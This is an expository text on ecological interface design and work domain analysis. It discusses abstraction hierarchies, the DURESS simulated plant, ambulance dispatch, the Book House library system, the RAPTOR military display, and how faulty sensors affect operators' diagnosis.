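Vicente and Rasmussen list several studies that fit both predictions. Duncker had people think aloud about practical problems, and de Groot did the same with world-class chess players. Other researchers studied expert programmers, Rasmussen studied professional technicians repairing equipment, and Itoh and colleagues studied nuclear plant operators, the group closest to the intended users. In each case, researchers could place the person's reasoning on an abstraction hierarchy, and in nearly every case the person moved from general functions to details.

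The test is lenient, despite the impressive range of occupations, because a hierarchy that runs from purposes to physical parts has room for almost anything a person might say about a machine. To show that people reason this way, researchers would have to find that this hierarchy fits what people say better than another structure does, such as a part-whole hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against reading too much into the wider research on expertise. Many studies report that experts organise their knowledge in a "functional hierarchy", but few define the term, so nobody can tell whether they mean this one.

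Two later works by supporters of the method don't settle the matter. Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, concluded from his experiment that a display based on the hierarchy matched experts' mental models better than a display of physical variables alone. These experts knew the theory of heat and flow, which is different from having run a plant for years. *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) claims that the hierarchy supports reasoning about unanticipated faults and has psychological relevance, but its evidence is detailed examples, which can show that such reasoning is possible but not that operators use it.

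Operators would still need inflow, outflow and volume to find a leak even if they rarely thought in levels, so the case for the hierarchy does not depend on this evidence alone. Whether operators think in levels matters more for how designers arrange the information and train people to search through it.

### Common mistakes

Interviews and manuals mostly describe tasks, so an analyst who starts from them may enter tasks in the hierarchy as functions. For example, "Adjust Heater 1" is a task that serves the function of heating, which goes on whether a person, a computer or nobody is adjusting anything. If tasks get into the model, the display will support the ways of working the analyst happened to learn about, and work domain analysis will lose its main advantage over task analysis.

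Another mistake is to mix levels. Bahill, Szidarovszky and colleagues call this a common error in system models in general, and give examples of the confusion it causes, in *Valid models require defined levels*. In DURESS, an analyst might put "heat source" and "pump A" on the same level. The why-what-how test would give odd results, since one is a function and the other a piece of equipment.

The definitions given above suggest a check for each kind of mistake:

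| Mistake | Example in DURESS | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Task entered as a function | "Adjust Heater 1" | Imagine that nobody is on shift. Does the item still describe the plant? |
| Levels mixed | "Heat source" beside "pump A" | Read along the row. Do all the items use the same vocabulary? |
| Part shown as a means | A valve linked upwards to "feedwater stream A" | Is the lower item a piece of the upper one, or a way of achieving it? |
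| Sequence shown as a means | "Fill" linked upwards to "heat" | Does the lower item bring about the upper one, or only come before it? |
| Variable left out | Energy balance without the outflow | Write out the equation. Does every symbol appear in the hierarchy? |

Items without links are also worth checking. If an item isn't linked to anything above it, either the plant doesn't need it or the analyst has missed a purpose. The second feedwater stream in DURESS, for example, seems unnecessary unless the hierarchy includes the purpose of maintaining supply when a pump fails. If a function isn't linked to anything below it, the analyst has not yet found the equipment that performs it.

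The analyst can then trace a few known faults upwards. For a leak, the links should run from the reservoir to the storage of water and heat, then to the two balances and the goals. If they stop partway, a link is missing. This step uses faults only to test the finished model, because building the model from them would mean working from a list of known faults again.

### When analysts disagree

Two competent analysts can produce different hierarchies that both pass all these checks. Vicente and Rasmussen accept this in principle, saying that the choice of levels depends on the observer's knowledge and interest in controlling the system. They also describe Woods and Hollnagel's goal-means network, a variant that shares nearly all the hierarchy's properties. Analysts also disagree about the system's boundaries, as in the dispute over whether to include automatic controllers.

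One way to measure the disagreement is to have two people model the same plant separately and count the links they share. If each draws 20 links and 15 are the same, they have drawn 25 different links between them and agree on 60 percent. That percentage does not show how serious the differences are. If the analysts have put the same variable on different levels, the display may group it differently but will still include it. If one of them has left out the outflow, the operator will be unable to find a leak. It therefore makes sense to compare the variables and equations before the levels. Even full agreement would not prove the model right, since both analysts may have relied on the same outdated drawing of the plant.

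### Multilevel flow modelling

Morten Lind, an engineer at the Technical University of Denmark, argues in *Making sense of the abstraction hierarchy in the power plant domain* (2003) that the hierarchy itself has methodological and conceptual problems, and illustrates them with examples from power plants.

Such a problem can arise with a pump that circulates water. According to DTU, Lind's university, the pump circulates the water by converting energy, so the why-what-how test should put energy conversion below water circulation. But the five levels for process control put energy flows under abstract function, one level above generalized function, where circulating water belongs. The analyst therefore has to go against either the test or the order of the levels.

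A defender of the hierarchy could answer that two kinds of energy are involved. The heat that a power plant exists to deliver belongs near the top, while the electricity that drives a pump is a detail of the equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen also called the hierarchy a framework for building models, with levels that vary from one domain to another, and admitted in 1990 that it was not yet a mature formalism. These replies are reasonable, but the more freedom analysts have to choose and interpret the levels, the harder it is to tell a legitimate difference from a mistake.

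Lind's alternative, multilevel flow modelling, gives analysts less freedom. They describe a plant's flows of mass and energy with a fixed set of functions, such as source, transport, storage and sink, and link these functions to the goals they serve. The functions have defined meanings, so a computer can reason about them with general rules. In DURESS, Reservoir 1 would be a storage of water between two transports, one in and one out. If the storage is low, a rule gives the possible causes, which are too little water coming in or too much going out. The same rule works for any tank in any plant. Lind and Zhang, in *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and its application for NPP*, apply the method to finding faults in nuclear power plants, with a cooling system as their example.

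The two methods may be less opposed than this suggests. In *Model-Based Approaches for Analyzing Cognitive Work*, Burns and Vicente (2001) modelled the same power plant boiler with both methods and a decision ladder. They concluded that the abstraction hierarchy represents the structure of the work domain, multilevel flow modelling represents its goals, and the decision ladder represents the tasks of the people or machines that act on it. Vicente is not a neutral judge, but this division fits what each method produces. A team that wants a computer to suggest causes has good reason to choose Lind's method, because a program can run its rules, but showing people the plant's constraints requires the equations and equipment limits that the hierarchy collects.

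Even with a stricter vocabulary, an analyst still has to judge which flows to include and which goals they serve. Lind (2017) acknowledges that the process of building a multilevel flow model has not reached the same high level of sophistication as the method's concepts and reasoning rules.

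## Analysing work shaped by people's intentions

The hierarchy for DURESS has mass and energy balances at the abstract function level. No such equation determines which ambulance a dispatcher should send or which novel a reader will enjoy. Analysts who applied the method to work shaped by people's intentions had to put something else at that level, and then ask whether it would still help people notice problems.

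### Causal and intentional domains

A work domain is causal to the extent that the laws of nature determine what happens in it, and intentional to the extent that people's goals, rules and conventions do. Rasmussen and his colleagues later sorted domains into three categories by coupling, which is how much the parts of a system depend on one another. *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* (Wong, 1997) describes these categories.

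A power station is tightly coupled. If a valve closes, the flow changes regardless of anyone's intentions, and an engineer can calculate by how much. An ambulance service is more loosely coupled, because a dispatcher's instruction takes effect only if a crew acts on it, and staff use their own judgement within the service's rules. A public library is even more loosely coupled, because readers decide what to look for and when, and one reader's choice rarely affects another's.

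*Graphical User Interface Using Perception-Action Icons and a Method Thereof* (Bennett, Shattuck and colleagues, 2007), a patent application for a military display, describes a similar range from law-driven to intent-driven domains. For law-driven work, it recommends geometric graphics that reflect the physical constraints. For intent-driven work, where users are often untrained, it recommends a spatial metaphor such as the personal computer desktop. The application places military command between the two, because command depends on weapons and sensors but also on the mission and the enemy's intentions. Hospital work is also mixed, since a patient's blood pressure depends on physiology, while the order of the operating list depends on priorities and staffing rules.

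Loose coupling and intentional control are distinct, though they often occur together. A bank's payment system exists by convention, yet one missing payment may hold up many others. An analyst therefore needs to find out both what governs the parts' behaviour and how quickly a problem in one part will affect the rest.

### What replaces the conservation laws

*Function abstraction and meaning implications for sensemaking* (2017) treats the physical laws at the abstract function level as limits on how a purpose might be achieved. In an intentional domain, the analyst can look for other such limits.

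Some of them are still balances. For a hospital ward,

*N*end = *N*start + *A* − *D*

where *N*start and *N*end are the numbers of patients at the start and end of a shift, *A* is the number who arrive and *D* the number who leave. A ward that starts with 20 patients, admits 5 and discharges 3 should have 22. If the nurses count 21, either somebody has left unnoticed or a record is wrong. The same arithmetic works for the money in an account and the vehicles in a fleet.

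Authority also passes from one person to another, but it is not conserved, because a commander who delegates a decision can usually still make it. The analyst can only record who may approve what. People use values and priorities, such as speed, fairness and economy, to choose between physically possible actions. These values and priorities often conflict, and no law determines how much of one is worth giving up for another.

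### Dispatching ambulances

Displays based on the abstraction hierarchy had helped people diagnose and respond to problems in causal systems. In *The ecological approach to interface design*, Wong, Sallis and O'Hare (1998) asked whether the hierarchy is also useful in intentional domains, where it was unclear whether such displays would support decisions. Wong tests the idea on ambulance dispatch in a working paper with almost the same title. The middle column below gives the main entries in his hierarchy, and the right-hand column shows one way to redraw it.

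| Wong's level | Wong's entries | Redrawn without tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dispatch ambulances to medical emergencies | Emergency patients get an ambulance |
| Priorities | Dispatch within three minutes; minimise disruption | The same priorities, and the balance of free and busy ambulances |
| Processes | Call-taking, planning, dispatch, coordination | Transport, treatment, communication, cover for each district |
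| Functions | Record the call, assess the need, find the nearest free ambulance, assign it | What each crew, vehicle, radio and road can do |
| Objects | Jobs, available ambulances, map, stations | Location and condition of every ambulance, station, road and patient |

Wong tried to use his hierarchy to work out a response to an imagined major incident, such as a train derailment, and concluded that it gave very little guidance. A plant operator looking for a failed valve can trace the effects through fixed connections, but a dispatcher wants to know which ambulances are free and where they are, and ambulances move around. The emergency also happens outside the system that the hierarchy describes. Wong thought that dispatchers and army commanders needed a map instead, showing where each unit is, what it is doing, what the terrain allows, and what limits people have set, such as a line that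 defenders must hold.

He also wondered whether he had drawn the hierarchy incorrectly, and there is good reason to think he had. "Record the call" is a task, because it would stop if nobody were on shift. The boundary is also too narrow, because the hierarchy mostly describes the dispatch centre's own routine. Wong noted that the lowest level should perhaps show each of the 42 ambulances and its status, as a plant model would show each valve. These changes would make the map he wanted part of the hierarchy.

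Wong doubted that even this would help a dispatcher decide which ambulances to send. An example with invented numbers suggests that it could. Of the 42 ambulances, 30 are on jobs and 12 are free, with 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 in five districts. The derailment needs 8. Wong's second priority is to avoid taking ambulances off other jobs or leaving a district without cover. Keeping one in each district leaves only 12 − 5 = 7 to send, so the dispatcher must either send a district's last ambulance or take one off another job. The difficulty is a conflict between priorities, not a fault or a mistake. A map with these numbers would show how each choice affects cover and other jobs, though the dispatcher would still have to choose.

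### The Book House

At Risø, Annelise Mark Pejtersen and her colleagues developed the Book House, a computer system that helped library visitors find fiction. According to *The Book House visual design*, the designers used studies of real conversations between readers and librarians to identify people's search strategies and the features of a book they asked about. They then arranged icons in a spatial metaphor so that novices could search by selecting objects on the screen.

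Visitors could search by a book's features, look for books similar to one they knew, or browse pictures or book descriptions. The classification had 13 dimensions, including plot, setting, readability and emotional experience, and the designers indexed 3,500 books with about 6,000 keywords. The library's stock limits what a reader can find, even though no physical law governs the reader's taste, and the screen made that limit visible. Every keyword on offer led to at least one book, whereas a typed search could fail because of a spelling mistake or a word missing from the database.

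Pejtersen (1989) reports a six-month evaluation in 1988 at the public library in Hjortespring, Denmark. Participants were the library's everyday users, from seven-year-olds to people over 50. The researchers logged searches, gave out questionnaires, and observed and interviewed users. Searching by features was the most popular strategy, accounting for 31 percent of about 6,000 logged searches, although it had been the least popular and most difficult in an earlier study of manual searches. Another 116 users took home the database's description of the book they had borrowed, and 85 percent of them found it matched the book. People also began to borrow books they had ignored on the shelves because they "looked boring".

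The change in search strategy is good evidence that the system made a difficult kind of search easier. It is weaker evidence for the work analysis behind the system, because Pejtersen reports no control group, and a conventional computer catalogue might have produced some of the same benefit. Users also used the strategies in ways the designers had not intended. For example, the designers meant picture browsing to give people ideas, but some used it to look for a particular author.

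### Military command

Bennett, Posey and Shattuck (2008) applied ecological interface design to army command with RAPTOR, a display for battalion commanders. Unlike the Book House, a military display has to warn of danger. RAPTOR also looks nothing like the Book House, which is to be expected if, as *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* argues, ecological design is a process for exploring a work domain and has no particular visual form.

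In *Raptor*, Hall (2009) describes the hierarchy behind the display. It gives the purpose as coordinating forces to accomplish the mission, and the abstract function as allocating and using limited people, equipment and supplies. The two physical levels cover what vehicles and weapons can do, where they are, and how terrain and weather affect them. At the level of generalized function, however, Hall lists activities of commanders and their staff, such as making decisions and issuing orders, which are tasks, as in Wong's hierarchy.

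RAPTOR shows a map of the units, a timetable of their tasks and a set of supply gauges on one screen. Another graphic compares the current ratio of the two sides' strengths with the ratio predicted in the plan. According to Hall, US Army doctrine calls for a ratio of at least three to one when attacking a defended position. If a battalion with a strength of 36 attacks an enemy with a strength of 12, and loses 9 while destroying 2, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.7 and the commander may need to change the plan.

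The force ratio plays the role that an energy balance plays in a plant, but it is much less certain. Part of the enemy's strength is an estimate of forces not yet found, and somebody has to decide how much each weapon counts. In one of Hall's scenarios, a car bomb counted as much as a tank, for simplicity.

Hall summarises the 2008 trial by Bennett, Posey and Shattuck, which compared an enhanced version of RAPTOR with a baseline version. Serving US Army officers acted as battalion commander, watched a battle unfold and answered questions at six critical points. Those with the enhanced version referred to the mission plan 52 times, against 26 for the others, and to the operations order 24 times, against 15. The enhanced display seems to have kept the officers thinking about the plan, but the number of references does not measure the quality of their decisions.

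Hall's own experiment measured performance more directly. Sixteen army officers each used either RAPTOR or an experimental version of the army's existing interface, which relied on menus and separate reports. They played two 25-minute scenarios, an attack and a raid. Hall paused each scenario three times and asked for a situation report. Officers with RAPTOR took an average of 198 seconds and scored 21.5 out of 22, while those with the other interface took 363 seconds and scored 11.9. The RAPTOR group also reported critical information 38 seconds after it became available, compared with 108 seconds for the other group. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (Hall, Shattuck and Bennett, 2012) reports significant results in RAPTOR's favour on six of seven measures.

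These are large differences, even for a small group. But the officers spent much of their time finding and reporting facts, so any display that gathered those facts on one screen would have had an advantage. The main decision in each scenario was a choice among three courses of action that planners had already prepared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about unanticipated events.

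### What a broken rule reveals

People may have good reasons to break a rule, so a violation does not necessarily indicate a fault, whereas a balance that fails to add up in a plant means something is wrong with the plant, the measurements or the model. Naikar and Elix describe Bigley and Roberts's field study of a large fire department. One procedure forbids crews to approach a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described an incident where this was the main tactic. The department regarded such departures as legitimate if they served its goals and were unlikely to harm anyone. Authority also shifted during emergencies, as it did on US Navy aircraft carriers, and senior officers sometimes deferred to lower-ranked experts.

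A broken rule is weak evidence of a problem if crews often break it for good reasons, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a serious problem occurs on 100 of 10,000 shifts, and a warning appears on 95 of those 100. If the warning is based on a physical balance and also appears on 1 percent of the 9,900 normal shifts, there are 99 false warnings, so about half of all warnings are real. If it is based on a rule that crews break for good reasons on 20 percent of normal shifts, there are 1,980 false warnings, so fewer than one warning in 20 is real and people would soon learn to ignore it.

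One reply is that a display can show a departure from a rule or plan without marking it as a fault. RAPTOR has a screen that compares the planned positions and supplies of units with the actual ones, and the commander judges whether a difference matters. This works for a commander who knows the reasons for the plan, but someone who has just taken over may not know which differences are harmless.

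The means-ends links offer a more convincing reply because they connect a rule to its reason. The fire procedure exists to keep one crew from driving the fire into another. If a display shows where the crews are and which way the fire is moving, the officer in charge can see whether this is about to happen. Crews can sometimes break the procedure safely, but a fire moving towards a crew is dangerous even if everyone has followed the procedure. Designers should therefore show both the rule and the condition it protects, where the information is available.

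This does not help when people disagree about the goals. If two districts both want the last free ambulance, a display can show how long each would have to wait, but it cannot settle whose claim is stronger. The Book House had a milder version of this problem. Readers who disagreed with a book's description mostly objected to how it described the emotional content, such as whether the book was exciting.

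Some rules therefore make much better constraints than others. Counts of people, vehicles and money come closest to physical laws. Rules that equipment enforces are also dependable, because breaking them means getting past the equipment. Examples are a locked drug cabinet and a permission that stops a person or an AI agent from opening a file. A legal limit or a target like the three-minute dispatch time is usable if people accept it and somebody records the relevant events, although a missed target seldom shows why it was missed. Customary procedures are better shown as guidance than used to trigger alarms. An enemy's intentions are the least usable, because the enemy can change them and has good reason to hide them. The range of the enemy's weapons is a better constraint, since it limits what the enemy can do under any plan.

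## Deciding what to measure and preparing for faulty sensors

A hierarchy lists the relations a display should show, but an operator can check a relation only if the system has values for the quantities in it. On a hospital ward, somebody has to record each arrival and departure. A plant needs sensors, which cost money, drift and break. Designers therefore have to decide which quantities to measure, which to calculate from other readings, and how an operator will find out that a sensor is wrong.

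### From the hierarchy to a list of measurements

The designer goes through the hierarchy level by level and writes down every variable that an operator would need in order to tell whether each constraint holds. The next step is to ask whether an instrument can sense that variable directly. Here is what the list might look like for Reservoir 1 in DURESS, the simulated plant that heats and delivers water, if somebody built it with ordinary industrial instruments:

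| Level | Variable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Water temperature; flow to the users | Thermometer; outlet flow meter |
| Abstract function | Mass of water and how fast it changes | Calculated from a level gauge and the tank's dimensions |
| Abstract function | Energy entering, stored and leaving | Calculated from flows, temperatures, level and heater power |
| Generalized function | Flow from each feedwater stream | Flow meter on each inlet pipe |
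| Generalized function | Heat reaching the water | Estimated from the heater's electricity meter |
| Physical function | Valve, pump and heater states | Position, speed and power sensors |
| Physical form | Location and condition of equipment | Drawings, cameras, inspection |

The abstract function level consists of calculated values, also called derived variables, such as stored energy, which no instrument measures. Because an ecological display shows this level, it depends more on calculation than a conventional display, which usually leaves the level out.

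Designers also need to be careful at the physical function level, because it is easier to record the command sent to a component than what the component did. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's panel light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

Calculating a value can also make a check worthless. The mass balance has three terms: inflow, outflow and the rate at which the contents change. To save the cost of an outlet meter, a designer can measure the inflow and the rate of change and calculate the outflow. Suppose 10 kilograms a second enter and the level is steady, so the computer puts the outflow at 10. If the users are getting 8 and the other 2 are leaking away, the screen still shows 10 in and 10 out, because the computer assumed the balance held when it calculated the outflow. An operator needs measurements of all three terms to test the balance.

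An analyst can look for such gaps before anyone buys instruments. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* (1996) used abstraction hierarchies to examine how unreliable or faulty sensors would affect an operator's ability to interpret the information on the screen.

### A leak or a faulty meter

Now suppose the reservoir has all three instruments. The inlet meter reads 10 kilograms a second, the outlet meter reads 8 and the level is steady, so 2 kilograms a second are missing. The tank may be leaking. Or the inlet meter may read 2 too high, in which case only 8 kilograms a second are entering and no water is missing at all. (The outlet meter could also be reading low, but assume that the users' own meters confirm the 8.)

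A second flow meter on the inlet pipe, beside the first, shows which of the two explanations is right. It will read 10 if the tank is leaking and 8 if the first meter is biased. It should be a different type of meter, because two identical meters may go wrong in the same way.

The plant may already have an instrument that can do this job. Let the feedwater arrive at 10 °C and the reservoir stay at 40 °C. Escaping water is as warm as the rest, so the heater has to warm everything that comes in, whichever way it leaves. The energy balance then gives the inflow without using the inlet meter:

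*W*in = *Q* / [*c*p(*T* − *T*in)]

Here *Q* is again the heater's power and *c*p is the specific heat of water. If the heater is drawing about 1,256 kilowatts, 10 kilograms of water are entering each second, so the tank is leaking. If it is drawing about 1,005 kilowatts, only 8 are entering, so the meter is wrong.

Engineers call this kind of cross-check analytical redundancy. It costs less than another meter but depends on more assumptions. The temperature must be steady, the water well mixed, the heat losses small and the thermometers accurate. If the reservoir thermometer read 6 degrees low, the calculation would give 10 for a true inflow of 8, and the operator would look for a leak that did not exist.

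### One bad reading in several places

*Supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice in a supervisory air traffic control task* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes a general concern that operators may keep trusting an ecological display when the data behind it are unreliable. It traces the concern to a 1992 paper by Vicente and Rasmussen, who invented ecological displays, and to later work by Vicente.

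*Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) gives arguments on both sides of whether an ecological display helps operators detect sensor failures. The display contains redundant constraints, so a false reading should conflict with something else on the display. But it also makes the state of the system so easy to see that operators may mistake the display for the system itself.

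One faulty sensor can distort several graphics on an ecological display. Suppose 5 kilograms of water a second flow through Reservoir 1, the feedwater is at 10 °C, the heater supplies 628 kilowatts and the true temperature is 40 °C, but the thermometer reads 36. A conventional display shows one wrong number. An ecological display shows the temperature below its goal, and also too little stored energy and too little energy leaving through the outlet. All three graphics make the water look too cold because they rely on the same thermometer. An operator who treats them as independent evidence will turn up the heater and overheat the water.

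On the same screen, the operator can also see that 84 kilowatts of the metered heat supply are unaccounted for, because heating the water to 36 °C would take only 544. That could mean a heat loss or a faulty instrument, and either is worth checking before adjusting the heater. If the designers had calculated the heat supply from the balance instead of metering it, the screen would show 544 kilowatts going in and the operator would see no discrepancy. A wrong aircraft position can similarly mislead an air traffic controller by making an unsafe course look clear.

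Bijsterbosch describes control theorists as wanting to automate the whole diagnosis because they fear that people will overlook faulty sensors. Supporters of ecological design reply that an automatic model may be inadequate in an event nobody anticipated. This reply is only partly convincing, because a computer that compares both sides of a balance will reliably register a mismatch at any hour, whatever the cause. It is much worse at explaining a mismatch whose cause lies outside its model. The sensible division is to have the computer calculate and flag the mismatch, and to show the operator the readings that produced it.

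### Tests with too few instruments

In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis with an Ecological Interface* (2004), Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson tested what happens when instruments are scarce. Using Pasteurizer II, a small simulated pasteurization plant, they compared an ecological display with a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows readings on a drawing of the pipes and equipment. They tested each display with a minimally adequate set of instruments and with a fuller set.

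People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set of sensors. With the minimal set, performance fell for both displays, but much further for the ecological one. People then did slightly worse with the ecological display than with the piping diagram, although that difference was not statistically significant.

This experiment shows that an ecological display can be the better choice in a well-instrumented plant, but that most of its advantage can disappear in a poorly instrumented one. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues overstate this result when they list the experiment among several that have "proven otherwise" about the worry over unreliable data. The arithmetic of the missing outlet meter suggests that the advantage shrinks because, with few sensors, more of the displayed values are calculated and fewer balances can reveal a fault by failing to add up. For a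 company considering an ecological display for an old plant, the steep drop in performance with few sensors matters more than the best score, because the plant's existing sensors were probably chosen for a different kind of display.

### Detecting a fault and explaining it

Burns (2000), in *Putting It All Together*, compared three displays that showed the same data but differed in how close related items were to each other on the screen and in time. Items are close in time if an operator can see them together, and far apart if the operator has to call up one view after another. She used a simulated coal-fired power plant with 402 variables, far larger than DURESS.

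People detected faults fastest with a low level of integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. Burns pointed out that this display had no extra data and "showed the data in relation to one another in a meaningful way". Additional sensors therefore can't explain the result.

One plausible explanation for the split is that a person can spot an odd number without knowing what it is connected to, but has to compare several readings to work out whether a pipe or a meter is at fault. If so, a designer can use a plain alarm or a simple row of readings to draw attention to a problem, and the integrated view to help the operator explain it.

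### Noise and bias

Sensor readings also fluctuate when nothing is wrong with the sensors. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in selected low-level sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the simulation. One group of participants used an ecological display and the other used a comparison display. St-Cyr's dissertation on the same problem, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (2006), describes the comparison display as giving each sensor its own indicator.

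The ecological group reached the target values significantly faster at every level of noise. Their control was also steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the targets. This is good evidence that the display still helps under moderate noise, but weaker evidence that it protects people against noise in particular, because Carrasco, Jamieson and St-Cyr (2014), in *Revisiting three ecological interface design experiments*, found the same two advantages without any special disturbance.

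Noise is also a milder problem than bias. Noisy readings scatter around the true value, so they average out, and an operator can see them jitter. A meter that always reads 2 units too high looks steady, and averaging doesn't correct it. The noise experiment therefore leaves open the original worry that people would trust a display that is consistently wrong.

Designers do need to watch how noise affects derived variables, especially rates of change. Suppose each reading of the reservoir's contents has a typical random error of *σ* = 5 kilograms. A rate calculated from two independent readings taken Δ*t* seconds apart has a typical error of

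√2 *σ* / Δ*t*

With readings one second apart, the error is about 7 kilograms a second, too large to detect a leak of 2 kilograms a second. With readings a minute apart, the error falls to about 0.12 and the leak is easy to detect. The longer interval adds a delay of a minute, which is harmless for a large tank but not in a cockpit.

### A test in the cockpit

Borst, Mulder and Van Paassen's *Design and Simulator Evaluation of an Ecological Synthetic Vision Display* (2010), an aviation study often cited on this question, compared two versions of a display that gives the pilot a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead. One was a baseline, and the other, the ecological version, added higher-level information about what the aircraft could do. According to Bijsterbosch, the ecological version made malfunctioning flaps and engines more obvious and improved pilots' awareness of the terrain, but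 it also raised their workload.

However, the flap and engine failures were faults in the aircraft rather than in its sensors. When an engine loses power and the sensors measure the loss correctly, the display is working as designed. The study supports the claim that people can see when a constraint is broken, but it provides little evidence about whether they can distinguish that from a faulty sensor.

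### What designers should do about bad data

An operator can catch a faulty sensor when the screen shows at least one relation that includes its reading, the other values in that relation come from independent sensors, and the error is large compared with the noise. The operator will probably miss the error when the computer has used that same relation to calculate a missing value, or when every other reading that could reveal the error depends on that sensor.

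Before building anything, designers can use a simulation of the plant to check whether operators would notice a faulty sensor. They shift one sensor at a time by a realistic amount and see whether any balance on the screen visibly fails. If none does, an error in that sensor can mislead the operator without showing on the display. Designers can then add another sensor or a second way of calculating the same quantity, and show the two results side by side. If neither is feasible, the display should mark the value as calculated and should not present a balance that can't fail as a check.

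When a balance fails, the operator has to find out which reading to doubt. It helps if selecting a graphic shows the sensors that feed it. In the thermometer example, the operator would then see that the three alarming graphics all relied on the same sensor.

Adding sensors everywhere does not solve the problem, because sensors fail too. If each of a plant's 400 sensors has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, about four will fail each year on average. Money for extra sensors is best spent on duplicating readings that are used in many relations, or that could lead an operator to do something dangerous if they were wrong.

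When an instrument fails, operators have to use the backup. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) used a simulated machine interface and found, as their title indicates, that training can make operators adapt poorly to such failures. Operators who have practised only with working instruments learn which ones to look at and may keep looking at them after they fail. Training should therefore include sessions in which a familiar gauge is wrong and operators have to detect the error from the rest of the display.

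## Turning constraints into displays people can read

An operator who sees a tank's inflow, outflow and contents only as numbers must do arithmetic to find a leak. Ecological interface design tries to display these values so that the operator can see the leak without calculating. The idea and the name come from the American psychologist James J. Gibson's ecological approach to perception.

### Gibson and affordances

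Gibson argued that animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, rather than first registering shapes and sizes and then working out what to do with them. He called these possibilities affordances. Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, gives the example of a frozen lake that a wolf can walk on but an elephant cannot. The ice is the same for both, so an affordance depends on the animal as well as on its surroundings. In *The Meaningful Environment*, a chapter of his 1979 book, Gibson argues that people can discover meaning in the world as he describes it, whereas they would have to add it themselves if they perceived only what physics describes.

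Much of this thinking grew out of driving and flying. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks described a driver as steering within a "field of safe travel", the region ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. According to van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, later researchers showed that the visual angles of objects, and the rates at which they grow, indicate the limits of this field. For an object straight ahead, the time left before a collision is roughly

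*θ* / (d*θ*/d*t*)

where *θ* is the angle that the object fills in the driver's view. A lorry 2.5 metres wide and 50 metres away fills 0.05 radians. If the car is closing at 10 metres a second, that angle grows by 0.01 radians a second, and the ratio is 5 seconds. The driver needs neither the distance nor the speed, because the changing image already contains the quantity that matters.

Control room operators can't see mass or energy flowing through a reactor, and the usual panel has one indicator for each sensor. In their 1990 paper, Vicente and Rasmussen compare such a panel to a ruler, borrowing a distinction from the psychologist Sverker Runeson. A person with a ruler can find the area of a triangle, but has to know the formula and do the calculation. A polar planimeter measures the area of any flat figure without measuring a length. Runeson called the ruler a rote instrument and the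 planimeter a smart one, and thought that perception worked like the planimeter. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to work that way too. Gibson had studied how patterns in light correspond to facts about the world. A display designer works in reverse, starting with a fact about the plant and creating a pattern that corresponds to it.

### Whether anyone can perceive a reactor directly

The obvious objection is that the laws of optics determine how light reflects from a landscape, but not what a reactor display shows. A designer chooses the display's variables, sensors measure them and a program draws them. A mistake at any of these stages can produce a misleading picture that looks clear.

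Vicente and Rasmussen raise this objection and reply that directness is a matter of degree. Someone looking through infrared goggles sees the shapes of objects but not their colours, and still has much less to infer than someone reading a list of temperatures. Vicente and Rasmussen want the computer to be as transparent as possible, so that operators have little left to infer. A person who doubts what they see on a hillside can walk closer to check. But Vicente and Rasmussen accept that an operator who doubts a graphic cannot look behind it, and they write, "You have to trust the designer".

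A person can sit on a human-made chair but cannot turn a picture of a valve unless someone has connected it to the real valve. This weakens another possible reply, that Gibson saw no sharp break between natural and human-made surroundings, as Koutamanis points out. Van Paassen and colleagues offer a better comparison in the artificial horizon, the cockpit instrument that shows an aircraft's attitude when cloud hides the ground. Pilots can rely on it because the drawn horizon moves with the real one.

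*Affordances in Activity Theory and Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Albrechtsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2001) uses the psychologist William Gaver's terms to describe what can go wrong. A hidden affordance is a possible action that nothing on the screen reveals, such as using a spare feedwater stream that the designer left out. A false affordance is an action that appears possible but isn't, such as using a button for a disconnected pump. The paper also reports that Donald Norman, who popularised affordances among designers, rejected direct perception and thought that users depend heavily on learned conventions.

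The objection is right that operators do not perceive a reactor just as they perceive a hillside. But the design method requires only that a shape on the screen keeps a fixed relation to the process and that operators can learn to see that relation quickly. Experiments can test this without settling what an affordance is, a term for which Koutamanis lists half a dozen competing definitions.

### Why displays should suit the eye

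In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen argued for such displays without relying on Gibson. Their argument starts from the advantages of perception over reasoning, which Brunswik had shown with judgements of size. Hammond and colleagues had highway engineers make three kinds of professional judgement from material designed to encourage either intuition or analysis. As in Brunswik's experiment, analysis produced some extreme errors. Once the researchers had removed the effect of unsystematic errors, intuition was often more accurate than analysis.

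People also choose to rely on perception when they can. Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experts in firefighting, military operations and engineering design about more than a hundred difficult, non-routine decisions. Even then, the experts often recognised a workable action instead of comparing options. Alex Kirlik trained people on a complex supervisory task and found that he could model their skilled behaviour almost entirely with perception and action.

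People keep this preference even when the display does not justify it. Hollnagel's control engineers treated a process as if it were laid out as drawn. He called this surface control, meaning that they followed the look of the screen instead of a model of the process. Vicente and Rasmussen list three results: operators forget properties that the screen omits, rely on cues that only partly match the state of the process, and treat subsystems as independent if the screen does not show the connection. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a similar effect with incomplete fault trees. People neglected the missing faults, and explicitly telling them to consider faults that were not shown only reduced the neglect. They also judged a fault more important when the diagram split it into two branches.

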